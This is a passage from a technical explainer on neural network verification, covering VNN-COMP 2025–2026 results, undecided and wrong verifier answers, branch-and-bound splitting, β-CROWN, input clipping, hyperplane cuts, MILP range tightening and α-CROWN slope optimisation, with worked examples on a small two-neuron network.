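The largest gap is on safeNLP, where CORA, which uses zonotopes, left 26% of the safe queries unproved. The networks are small, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, but they have 30 inputs, compared with 5 for ACAS Xu, and the time limit is only 20 seconds. Verifiers that use other methods also left many safe queries unproved. Of the 421 safe queries, nnenum, which uses star sets, proved 321, and NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, proved 327.

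On the 2025 selection of safeNLP queries, NeuralSAT proved 425 of 433, so its share of unproved safe queries fell from 22% to 2% in a year. CORA's share fell only from 26% to 22%.

The cora benchmark, named after the tool, uses image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons and also has short time limits. Even α,β-CROWN left 22 of the benchmark's queries undecided, so the exact number of safe ones is unknown. Koller and colleagues ran CORA on a laptop, while the competition used a server with three times the GPU memory, so better hardware might have narrowed these gaps.

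### Undecided and wrong answers in the competitions

The main track of the 2025 competition had 2,699 queries. Kaulen and colleagues scored them twice, once with no tolerance for counterexamples that narrowly miss the unsafe set and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. The table uses the second scoring. "Undecided" is the total number of queries minus the other columns.

| Verifier | Proved | Falsified | Undecided | Penalties |
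|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 124 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,370 | 1,055 | 257 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,072 | 1,018 | 607 | 2 |
| CORA | 908 | 946 | 825 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 1,103 | 0 |
| NNV | 728 | 354 | 1,598 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 740 | 317 | 1,205 | 437 |

Some queries go undecided for reasons other than loose bounds, because some tools can't read certain types of network and others crash or run out of memory. The comparison is cleaner on safeNLP, where every tool in the table could run the networks and α,β-CROWN settled every query. PyRAT found all 647 violations and proved 331 properties, and the 102 queries it left undecided were all safe.

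The 124 queries that α,β-CROWN left undecided all involved images: 71 came from CIFAR-100, 25 from TinyImageNet, 27 from the cora benchmark and 1 from metaroom. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet counts make typical images look harder than they are, because these benchmarks exclude the images that plain CROWN could verify.

Most of the penalties were for claiming that an unsafe network was safe. SobolBox estimates the output range from samples and a local search, so its range can be too small. On safeNLP, at least 382 of its "safe" verdicts were wrong. CORA wrongly reported proofs for 18 of the 50 SoundnessBench queries, all of which have known counterexamples, and NeuralSAT did so for 12. NNV's 19 penalties came from CIFAR-100, where it reported 190 proofs out of 200 although α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples. NNV's statistical method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees,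 may explain these errors.

That leaves five penalties for NeuralSAT and two for CORA. These probably involve unsafe networks too. On CIFAR-100, for example, NeuralSAT's 25 falsified queries and four penalties add up to 29, the number of counterexamples α,β-CROWN found. NeuralSAT may have reported those four networks as safe or submitted counterexamples that failed the check.

The reasons that organisers and developers have given for failed counterexamples, such as the bug in Agate, don't involve loose bounds. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding differed between types of hardware, so a violation on the tool's machine could disappear on the organisers'. Koller and colleagues attribute many penalties in 2024 to incorrectly formatted counterexamples.

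Rounding can also leave the correct verdict in doubt. On the 100 queries in the metaroom benchmark, PyRAT reported 97 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 5 counterexamples, so they disagreed on at least two. Neither tool received a penalty under the strict scoring, but PyRAT received two under the tolerant scoring, so the network's outputs in the disputed cases probably lie almost exactly on the boundary of the unsafe set.

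### Bounds without splitting in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of the 3,373 queries in the main track and falsified 1,182, with one penalty, which leaves 208 (6%) undecided. Vibecheck came second, with 1,947 proved, 1,161 falsified and no penalties. CORA proved 878 and falsified 898, but it had results on only 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

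SuperSimple gives a rough idea of what current bounds can do without splitting. If its PGD search finds no counterexample, it tries CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many.

That quarter is probably too low for ordinary queries. SuperSimple had results on only 17 benchmarks, so some of the missing proofs are for networks it couldn't handle in time or at all. Several benchmarks are also weighted towards difficult queries. One of them, Relusplitter, uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons.

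### Image classifiers: proved, broken or undecided

For an image classifier, researchers usually report how many test images remain correctly classified under every permitted change. Verifiers and attacks give a lower and an upper limit on that share:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after an attack meant to change its answer. Images counted in the second share but not the first are undecided, because the verifier has not proved them robust and the attack has not broken them.

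Treating every unproved image as a violation would be correct for the images that the attack broke and could be wrong only for the undecided ones. The share of images that are false alarms is therefore at most the gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* gives results for six convolutional networks trained with a mixture of adversarial examples and interval bounds. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. The table's last column adds the undecided images to the proved ones, which gives the upper limit on robust accuracy.

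| Data set and permitted change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved robust | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
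| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

Overall, 2,994 of the 60,000 images (5%) were undecided, and nearly half of these were for the wide CIFAR-10 network at the smaller radius. α,β-CROWN couldn't prove robustness for 2,509 of the images this network classified correctly, and 1,433 of those were undecided. Up to 57% of the "unsafe" verdicts on these 2,509 images could therefore be false, compared with up to 6% for the standard network at the larger radius.

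Because some images remain undecided, ranking networks by certified accuracy may also favour the one that is easier to verify over the one that is more robust. At the smaller radius, the standard CIFAR-10 network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide network, 66.0% against 60.3%. But the wide network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, above the standard network's upper limit of 72.6%.

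Not every undecided image is a false alarm, because even strong attacks miss some counterexamples, as SoundnessBench showed. The number of false alarms is between zero and the full gap. These networks were also trained in a way that makes verification easier. An ordinary classifier would probably have a much wider gap, since Mao and colleagues found that interval bounds are loose without such training.

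### Larger networks and language models

A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how much a verifier will leave unproved. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about it, proving 17 and finding a counterexample to the other. The star-set tool nnenum proved 14, PyRAT proved 13 and NNV proved none. The queries allow changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image, and small changes leave most neurons stable even in a very large network.

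Vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters were harder to verify. They process images with attention, which multiplies computed values and so needs relaxations for operations other than ReLU. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 queries about them, PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT proved 67. No tool found a counterexample, and the designers had already removed images for which an intensive PGD attack found one. Many of the 75 queries that α,β-CROWN left undecided may therefore be safe, but no exact results exist to check this.

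Competition results provide little evidence about language models. For the safeNLP queries, a language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, but the network being verified is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes those lists as input. A proof covers a box of these inputs. It doesn't cover the language model or show that every rewording of a sentence falls inside the box.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to single layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers and then examining that network's features. Ladner and Althoff asked how much the imitation could differ from the original layer when the input is rephrased. They used attacks to find a lower bound on the largest difference and a verifier to find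 an upper bound.

In GPT-2's later layers, the verified limit rose and the attacks also found larger differences, so the imitations are less accurate there. Loose bounds could have explained a rise in the verified limit alone. Training one imitation with a penalty on the size of its reachable set reduced the verified limit by about 90%.

The verifier could still guarantee a place in the top 20 after rephrasing for only two or three of the imitation's 20 most active features. Some of this instability is probably real, because GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the smallest rewordings, which replaced one word with a synonym.

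These results cover separate layers because verifiers can't yet propagate an input set through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff instead built each layer's input set from the values that rephrased sentences produced at that layer. Without bounds for the whole model, no one can say what share of a language model's safe properties a verifier could prove.

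## How does splitting the problem recover precision?

Bounds get tighter when the input set gets smaller. On the two-neuron network, halving an input box centred at the origin halves the zonotope's error. So when the bounds can't settle a query, a branch-and-bound verifier divides it into smaller queries and bounds each one separately. Most modern verifiers work this way, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes.

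### The branch-and-bound loop

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at the start contains only the original query.

1. Take a subproblem off the list and bound its outputs.
2. If the bounds exclude every unsafe output, the subproblem is safe. Drop it and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on a candidate counterexample. If the output is unsafe, stop and report *falsified*.
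4. If the candidate is spurious, choose a split, divide the subproblem into smaller ones that together cover it, and add them to the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty, which means *verified*, or until time runs out, which means *unknown*.

Any counterexample to the original query lies in at least one of the pieces, so the query is safe if every piece is safe. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves this for pieces that don't overlap. Overlaps would waste time but would not invalidate the proof.

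If the verifier stops early, it still has a valid bound, because the output can't exceed the highest upper bound among the pieces. After one split, that bound may already be lower than the one for the whole input set.

### Splitting the inputs of the two-neuron network

The zonotope's upper bound for the whole input square is 3, and unsafe outputs begin at 2.6. Suppose the verifier halves the range of x1. For x1 between −1 and 0, both h1 and h2 range over [−2, 1]. The ReLU formula gives λ = 1/3 and μ = 1/3, so

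y = (2/3)·x1 + 2/3 + (1/3)·e3 + (1/3)·e4 ≤ 4/3,

and this half is safe. For x1 between 0 and 1, both neurons range over [−1, 2], λ rises to 2/3, and the upper bound is 8/3, or about 2.67. That is slightly too high. The candidate counterexample is again (1, 0), where the real output is 2, so the verifier has to split this half again.

Splitting the range of x2 in half makes one neuron stable in each part. With x2 between 0 and 1, h1 is never negative, so it adds no error, while h2 ranges over [−1, 1].

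| Piece | Range of h1 | Range of h2 | Upper bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 in [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | [−2, 1] | 4/3 | 1 |
| x1 in [0, 1], x2 in [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | 2.5 | 2 |
| x1 in [0, 1], x2 in [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | 2.5 | 2 |

These three pieces cover the whole input set and all have bounds below 2.6, so the network is verified. The verifier computed five bounds in total, including the two that failed.

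The choice of split affects how much work the verifier does. If it had halved x2 first, both halves would have had an upper bound of 8/3, and halving x1 in each would have given four pieces and seven bounds. Halving x1 twice would have worked at least as well as the splits in the table, since the two parts of [0, 1] have upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4.

### Splitting its neurons

A verifier can also split the inputs into two subproblems by whether a particular neuron is active. That neuron's ReLU is linear in each, so its relaxation error disappears.

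Splitting on h1 first gives the case h1 ≤ 0, where y = ReLU(h2). The neuron h2 is still unstable, but its chord gives y ≤ h2/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which is low enough. In the case h1 ≥ 0, the bound is

y ≤ h1 + h2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3,

no better than before. Splitting this case on h2 settles it. If h2 ≥ 0, then y = h1 + h2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2, and if h2 ≤ 0, then y = h1 ≤ 2.

Three pieces are again enough to prove safety, but here each bound equals the true maximum of its piece. These pieces would also prove safety for any threshold above 2, whereas splitting the input would require more and smaller pieces as the threshold approached 2.

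### When does the loop finish?

Given enough time, neuron splitting on a ReLU network always finishes, because a linear program can decide any subproblem in which the verifier has fixed every neuron's state.

The number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, because each split replaces one subproblem with two. If every branch is 20 splits deep, there are about a million subproblems, and at 40 splits there are about a trillion. Verifiers limit this growth by computing new bounds after each split, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains. If a tighter relaxation within each subproblem ends every branch ten splits earlier, the number of subproblems falls by a factor of about a thousand.

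Input splitting has no last step, because a verifier can always halve a range again. The bounds approach the true values as the pieces shrink, so the loop ends if the network is safe by some margin. It may run forever if there is no margin. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a small network that computes max(x, y) for inputs between 0 and 1, with the property that the output never exceeds 1. After n halvings of x, the piece next to x = 1 still has an upper bound of

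1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1),

which is above 1 for every n. The difficulty is the corner (1, 1), where the output is exactly 1 and the neuron computing ReLU(y − x) is on the point of switching. Every box with that corner contains inputs on both sides of the line x = y, so the neuron stays unstable.

### Inputs or neurons?

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving one input range can narrow the ranges of neurons in every layer, and may stabilise many of them at once. Input splitting also works with any activation function. But halving every side of a d-dimensional box produces 2^d pieces. That is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, about a billion for the 30 inputs of safeNLP, and 2^3072 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

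For images, verifiers therefore usually split neurons. The size of the tree then depends on how many unstable neurons affect the property, and there may be few of these even when the network has thousands of inputs. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) tested their splitting rule only on image classifiers because input splitting would have been an easier alternative on ACAS Xu.

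Some tools can split both inputs and neurons. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA's entry in the 2025 competition split inputs and neurons together.

### Choosing the next split

The simplest rule for choosing which input to split is to halve the widest range. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that this ignores how strongly the network depends on each input. A rule called BaBSB estimates how much each split would improve the bound, usually from coefficients that the verifier has already computed. In the two-neuron network, both input ranges start equally wide, so the widest-range rule doesn't determine which to split. A rule based on the coefficients selects x1, because the upper bound is x1 + 2 and the coefficient of x2 is zero.

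BaBSR makes a similar estimate for each unstable neuron. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes bounds for the subproblems each would create, and chooses the split that improves the bounds most. By default, α,β-CROWN uses a version of FSB with an adjustable shortlist. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes Marabou's branching rule as an estimate of each neuron's effect on the "sum of infeasibilities", which measures how far the solver's current solution is from satisfying the actual ReLU constraints.

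In CORA, Koller and colleagues score inputs and neurons on one scale. They measure the size of the output zonotope by the square root of the sum of its squared generator entries. The score is the derivative of this size with respect to an input's half-width or a neuron's error, multiplied by that half-width or error. On ACAS Xu, splitting by this score took an average of 620 subproblems per query, compared with 8,581 for a score based on the network's gradient. A large gradient means the output changes quickly, but the enclosure may still be tight.

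Spurious counterexamples can also guide the choice of which neuron to split, an approach from program verification called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Li and colleagues use it to find the relaxed neurons that make the candidate counterexample look unsafe. In their example, two neurons have equal weight on the output. The first has the input range [−2, 18] and receives 8 at the candidate input, where its upper line is at 9 and the ReLU outputs 8. The second has the range [−4, 4] and receives 0, where its upper line is at 2 and the ReLU outputs 0. The second neuron contributes twice as much error at the point that blocks the proof, although a rule based on width would split the first.

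Their score multiplies this gap by the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient in the output bound and counts only errors from upper lines. α,β-CROWN already adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient steps, but it can't move an upper line without narrowing the neuron's range. When Li and colleagues also counted errors from lower lines, the average number of branches on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 578 to 43,855.

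The table compares mean branches and mean times for their rule, called DRG, with those for BaBSR and FSB inside α,β-CROWN.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

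The drop from 1,699 to 8 is the largest gain, but it comes from a few hard queries, since the median on that network was 1 branch with BaBSR and 0 with DRG. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was faster than DRG on three. DRG is therefore a better low-compute rule than BaBSR on some networks, but these results don't show that it improves on the kind of rule α,β-CROWN uses by default.

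### β-CROWN: using the split as a constraint

A neuron split makes one ReLU linear and restricts the inputs to those that put the neuron in the chosen state. Plain CROWN uses the linear ReLU but not the restriction, so it still computes its bounds over the whole input box.

In the two-neuron network, y = 2·x1 on the piece where h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0. The lower bound of 2·x1 over the whole box is −2, but adding the two conditions gives 2·x1 ≥ 0, so the output on this piece is never negative.

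A linear-programming solver would find that bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, obtain it without a solver by giving each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since h1 and h2 are non-negative in this piece, subtracting multiples of them can only lower an expression, so

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 0, this is CROWN's bound. With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0 for every input, which is the exact lower bound. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the multipliers to tighten the bound with a few gradient steps and stop at any time. In a deep network, the verifier adds these terms at each layer during back-substitution.

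Wang and colleagues prove that, with the best multipliers and lower slopes, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program with split constraints when both use the same ranges for the hidden neurons. β-CROWN can give a tighter bound if it also tightens those ranges.

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect pieces that contain no inputs. Suppose the network has a third neuron with input h3 = x1 − 0.5, and the verifier reaches the piece with h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≤ 0 and h3 ≥ 0. This piece is empty, because h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 0 together imply x1 ≤ 0, while h3 ≥ 0 requires x1 ≥ 0.5. Plain CROWN would still compute an output bound for it, and if that bound crossed the threshold, the verifier would have no neurons left to split. CROWN with neuron splitting is therefore incomplete unless a linear-programming solver checks for empty pieces.

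β-CROWN detects the contradiction through the bound it computes. Within the piece, 2·h3 − h1 − h2 can't be negative, yet it equals −1 for every input. Adding t times this expression to an upper bound keeps the bound valid and lowers it by t. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the bound falls below any threshold and the verifier discards the piece. Being able to discard contradictory pieces this way makes β-CROWN with neuron splitting complete.

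A solver can also record the conflict and skip every later piece with the same three neuron states. Kaulen and colleagues describe how NeuralSAT does this. The multipliers 2, 1 and 1 form a short certificate that another program can check with exact arithmetic. Gokavarapu proposes combining such certificates from all the pieces into one checkable proof for the whole query, but he has not tested this experimentally.

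β-CROWN's main advantage is speed, because its bounds use the same operations as CROWN and run in batches on a GPU. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 queries about a small CIFAR-10 classifier, with a limit of one hour per query.

| Bounding method | Mean time | Mean branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR splits | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
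| β-CROWN, BaBSR splits | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB splits | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN with FSB explored about 200 times as many branches as the linear programs did, in a twentieth of the time. The results for the other methods come from their own authors, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

This kind of search can recover much of the lost precision. In the paper's tests on an MNIST classifier trained on adversarial examples, CROWN alone proved only 1.0% of 200 images robust, while β-CROWN with splitting proved 70.5%. Attacks succeeded on enough of the other images that no verifier could have proved more than 76.5%. Splitting probably accounts for most but not all of the gain, since β-CROWN also optimises the lower slopes.

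### Discarding inputs that are already safe

Bounds that fail for a whole input set often succeed for part of it. In the two-neuron network, the zonotope is

y = 1 + x1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4,

which never exceeds x1 + 2. An unsafe output needs y ≥ 2.6, so every unsafe input must have x1 ≥ 0.6. The verifier has therefore already proved 80% of the input square safe and only has to examine the rest.

When x1 is in [0.6, 1], both neurons range over [−0.4, 2] and the zonotope's upper bound falls to 7/3 (about 2.33). This bound proves the property without a split. Ehlers's linear programs narrow the inputs in the same way.

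Koller and colleagues do this for any zonotope with matrix operations alone. Let the unsafe set be a·y ≤ b, and divide the output generators into those that belong to the inputs, G_in, and those that ReLU errors added, G_new. An unsafe input's factors e_in must satisfy

(a·G_in)·e_in ≤ b − a·c + ‖a·G_new‖₁.

The last term allows every error factor to take its most dangerous value, so the condition never removes an unsafe input. In the example, the condition becomes −x1 ≤ −2.6 + 1 + 1 = −0.6. CORA then shrinks the input set to a box around the remaining inputs, computes the bounds again, and can repeat both steps. After the first round, some safe inputs are gone, so the output zonotope no longer contains all the network's outputs, but it still contains every unsafe output.

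Finding the smallest such box would require solving linear programs. CORA instead uses a simple formula that gives a slightly larger box. On 45 ACAS Xu queries, computing exact boxes took an average of 823 seconds per query, while the formula took 1.0 second. The number of subproblems was almost the same, at 277.0 with exact boxes and 277.6 with the formula.

An ablation study compared CORA with and without input refinement on eight benchmarks. These are the results for four of them.

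| Benchmark | Mean subproblems: without / with | Mean time: without / with | Proved: without / with | Falsified: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1,611 / 652 | 0.7 s / 0.8 s | 138 / 138 | 47 / 47 |
| safeNLP | 4,402 / 1,529 | 1.6 s / 0.3 s | 298 / 311 | 575 / 652 |
| cora | 3.5 / 1 | 4.9 s / 0.1 s | 18 / 18 | 54 / 128 |
| tllverifybench | 118 / 111 | 18.7 s / 36.1 s | 15 / 15 | 17 / 17 |

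Refinement reduced the number of subproblems on all eight benchmarks, but each iteration can take longer. The longest iteration grew from 119 to 303 milliseconds on ACAS Xu and from 54 to 89 milliseconds on safeNLP. On ACAS Xu, the longer iterations cancelled the average time saved by having fewer subproblems, although the slowest query fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. Refinement increased the average time on all three benchmarks with five or fewer inputs. Plain input splitting was already fast on two of them, ACAS Xu and the aircraft taxiing controller. On the third, tllverifybench, refinement removed too few subproblems to make up for the time it added.

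Across the eight benchmarks, refinement found counterexamples for 155 more queries but proved only 13 more, all of them on safeNLP. This is probably because refinement concentrates the search on inputs that might be unsafe, which improves the candidate counterexamples as well as the bounds.

*Clip-and-Verify* applies a similar idea to the linear bounds in α,β-CROWN. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 again implies that only inputs with x1 ≥ 0.6 need further work. Neuron splits provide more such conditions. If a piece requires a neuron to be active, for instance, then any linear upper bound on that neuron's input must be at least zero. The method has two versions:

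- **Relaxed clipping** shrinks the input box until it fits tightly around the inputs that satisfy a condition. A simple formula gives each new side, and the verifier can then update every neuron's range from linear bounds it has already stored.
- **Complete clipping** uses the conditions directly when it bounds each neuron. For a single condition, it finds the exact best bound by optimising one multiplier. With several conditions, it adjusts the multipliers one at a time.

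Suppose the two-neuron network had another neuron with input 2·x1 + x2, and a split required h1 ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping would leave the new neuron's upper bound at 3, because x1 and x2 can each still take any value between −1 and 1. Complete clipping would lower the bound to 1, because 2·x1 + x2 = x1 + h1, where x1 is at most 1 and h1 is at most 0.

The paper measured both versions on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits inputs. Relaxed clipping worked better when the verifier clipped after each split instead of before it, so that both new boxes could use the condition found for the box they came from. The table shows that variant.

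| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With relaxed clipping | With complete clipping | Total time: relaxed / complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of controlled systems) | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s / 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s / 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s / 2,846 s |

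Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc. On nn4sys it removed only slightly more subproblems than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long. It was most useful on very hard queries. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had produced no answer after three days for one property about the stability of a simulated drone. With relaxed clipping it proved the property in 58 hours using 2.6 billion subproblems, and with complete clipping it took 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems.

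The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100, out of at most 168, and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet, out of at most 157.

### Cutting along other planes

Ordinary input splitting fails on the network that computes max(x, y) because it produces boxes with sides parallel to the axes, while the network's neuron switches along the diagonal x = y. Hjort and Rezine built a tool, DCut, that can cut the input space along any flat surface (a hyperplane), including this diagonal.

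DCut selects an unstable neuron and takes linear lower and upper bounds on its input. It then creates up to three subproblems: one where the lower bound is at least zero, so the neuron is active; one where the upper bound is at most zero, so it is inactive; and one where neither holds. It describes each subproblem with a box rotated to align with the cut, and finds the box's sides with linear programs. Their only variables are the network's inputs, so they are much smaller than programs for the whole network. DCut also keeps the neuron ranges it found in earlier steps. For the max(x, y) network, one cut along the diagonal proves that the output never exceeds 1.

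For first-layer neurons, such a cut is the same as a neuron split, because their inputs are exact linear functions of the network's inputs. In the two-neuron network, the splits on h1 and h2 cut the input square along its diagonals.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut on the ACAS Xu networks with ReluVal, which halves one input range at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.5% of the queries. On one query, it finished with 64 safe pieces and ReluVal with 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the queries, because solving linear programs took more time than it saved. DCut's loop is also not guaranteed to end, because the piece where neither bound determines the neuron's state may need to be cut again.

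### Which subproblem comes first?

A basic implementation handles subproblems in the order in which it created them. If the network is unsafe, a better order can reach a counterexample sooner. In their paper on order-leading search, Zhang and colleagues give each undecided subproblem the score

w·(depth/K) + (1 − w)·(p/p_min),

where K is the number of neurons, p is the amount by which the bounds miss the safety requirement, p_min is the worst such miss, and w is a weight, set to 1/2 in their experiments. The reasoning is that bounds are tighter deep in the tree, so a violation that persists there is more likely to be real, and a large miss is more suspicious than a small one.

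Their verifier, Oliva, has a greedy version that always follows the higher score. Another version picks some branches at random in case the score is misleading, often at first and less so as the search goes on. On 690 queries about five image classifiers, both versions had a median speed-up of about 2.2 times over the same verifier with the basic order, and the largest speed-up was 81 times. The greedy version's median speed-up was 6.9 times on one CIFAR-10 network but only 1.04 times on the smaller MNIST network.

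Zhang and colleagues argue that visiting subproblems in a new order should do little harm when the search finds no counterexample, since the verifier visits the same subproblems anyway. The new order can still delay a counterexample that the basic order would have found early, and in the worst case the greedy version ran 50 times slower. Reordering also can't shorten the proof of a safe property, because the verifier still has to bound every piece.

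## Can a tighter relaxation remove the need to split?

The two-neuron network needed splitting only because the zonotope's upper bound, 3, was above the threshold of 2.6. A relaxation with a bound below 2.6 would have settled the query without splitting. Several relaxations achieve this, but they take longer to compute, and on larger networks they usually reduce the number of splits without eliminating them.

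### Narrowing the ranges of hidden neurons

The size of a neuron's triangle or parallelogram depends on its input range [l, u], so narrower ranges tighten any relaxation. Ehlers computed them with linear programs. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers, can find the exact range. It describes an unstable ReLU with an extra variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

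a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a ≤ u·δ, a ≤ h − l·(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 these inequalities force a = h, and with δ = 0 they force a = 0. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle again.

In the two-neuron network, the ranges of h1 and h2 are already exact, so this can't lower the bound of 3. It helps from the next layer on. For example, the extra neuron z = ReLU(y − 2) is never active, but the zonotope gives its input the range [−3, 1] and the triangle programs give [−2, 1], so both treat it as unstable. A MILP gives [−2, 0], which proves the neuron is inactive and removes its error term.

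*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduces RefineZono, which adds both kinds of program to DeepZ. It uses MILPs in the early layers and linear programs in later ones, where MILPs become too slow. It refines neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights first. On the fully connected digit classifiers, the solver has about a second for each MILP and still returns a valid bound if it runs out of time. In the paper's worked example, DeepZ can't prove that one output always exceeds another, because its lower bound for the first is 1.65 and its upper bound for the second is 3.6. Refinement changes these bounds to 3.25 and 3, which proves that the first output is always larger.

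The table shows the share of images proved robust and the mean time per image on five of the ten networks tested.

| Network | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 610 neurons | 31% (0.6 s) | 47% (0.2 s) | 67% (194 s) |
| MNIST, 1,810 neurons | 12% (3.7 s) | 30% (0.9 s) | 38% (826 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 7% (1.4 s) | 13% (6 s) | 21% (748 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 neurons, robustly trained | 79% (7 s) | 78% (61 s) | 80% (193 s) |
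| CIFAR-10, 610 neurons | 31% (4 s) | 46% (0.6 s) | 46% (765 s) |

RefineZono proved more than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks and the same number on the other four. On the CIFAR-10 network in the last row, it took over 1,000 times as long and proved nothing extra.

Good starting ranges also speed up an exact solver. On a small MNIST network, a full MILP took 123 seconds per image with ranges from interval arithmetic, 35 with ranges from linear programs and 28 with ranges from zonotopes. The linear programs gave tighter ranges than the zonotopes, but those ranges took too long to compute.

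A MILP solver still splits, however, because it runs its own branch and bound on the δ variables. α,β-CROWN has combined MILP solving with its own splitting since its first competition. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), it used MILPs to compute the ranges of as many hidden neurons as time allowed, and a faster method for the rest, before it began splitting. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 version still used a MILP formulation on smaller networks.

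### Optimising the slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the faster method, α-CROWN. CROWN picks the slope λ of each lower line by a fixed rule. α-CROWN treats the slopes, which the paper writes as α, as free parameters and improves them by gradient steps, as in training. The verifier can stop after any step, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

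On the two-neuron network, gradient steps move CROWN's slopes from 1 to 0, which raises the lower bound from −2 to the exact value, 0. The upper bound stays at 3 because the chords' slopes are fixed.

Better slopes also narrow the ranges of later neurons. Suppose the network has a second-layer neuron

v = ReLU(ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2) − 2).

The input to v never exceeds 0. With slope 1, CROWN's upper bound for ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2) is 3, so v looks unstable and needs its own relaxation. Slope 0 lowers the bound to 2, which proves that v is inactive. A smaller improvement would have left v looking unstable but given it a smaller triangle, which would tighten the bounds on later layers.

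This is why α-CROWN, like β-CROWN, can give tighter bounds than a linear program whose hidden ranges are fixed. It still can't give tighter bounds than a verifier that also solves linear programs for every hidden neuron, since that gives the tightest ranges possible with the triangle relaxation.

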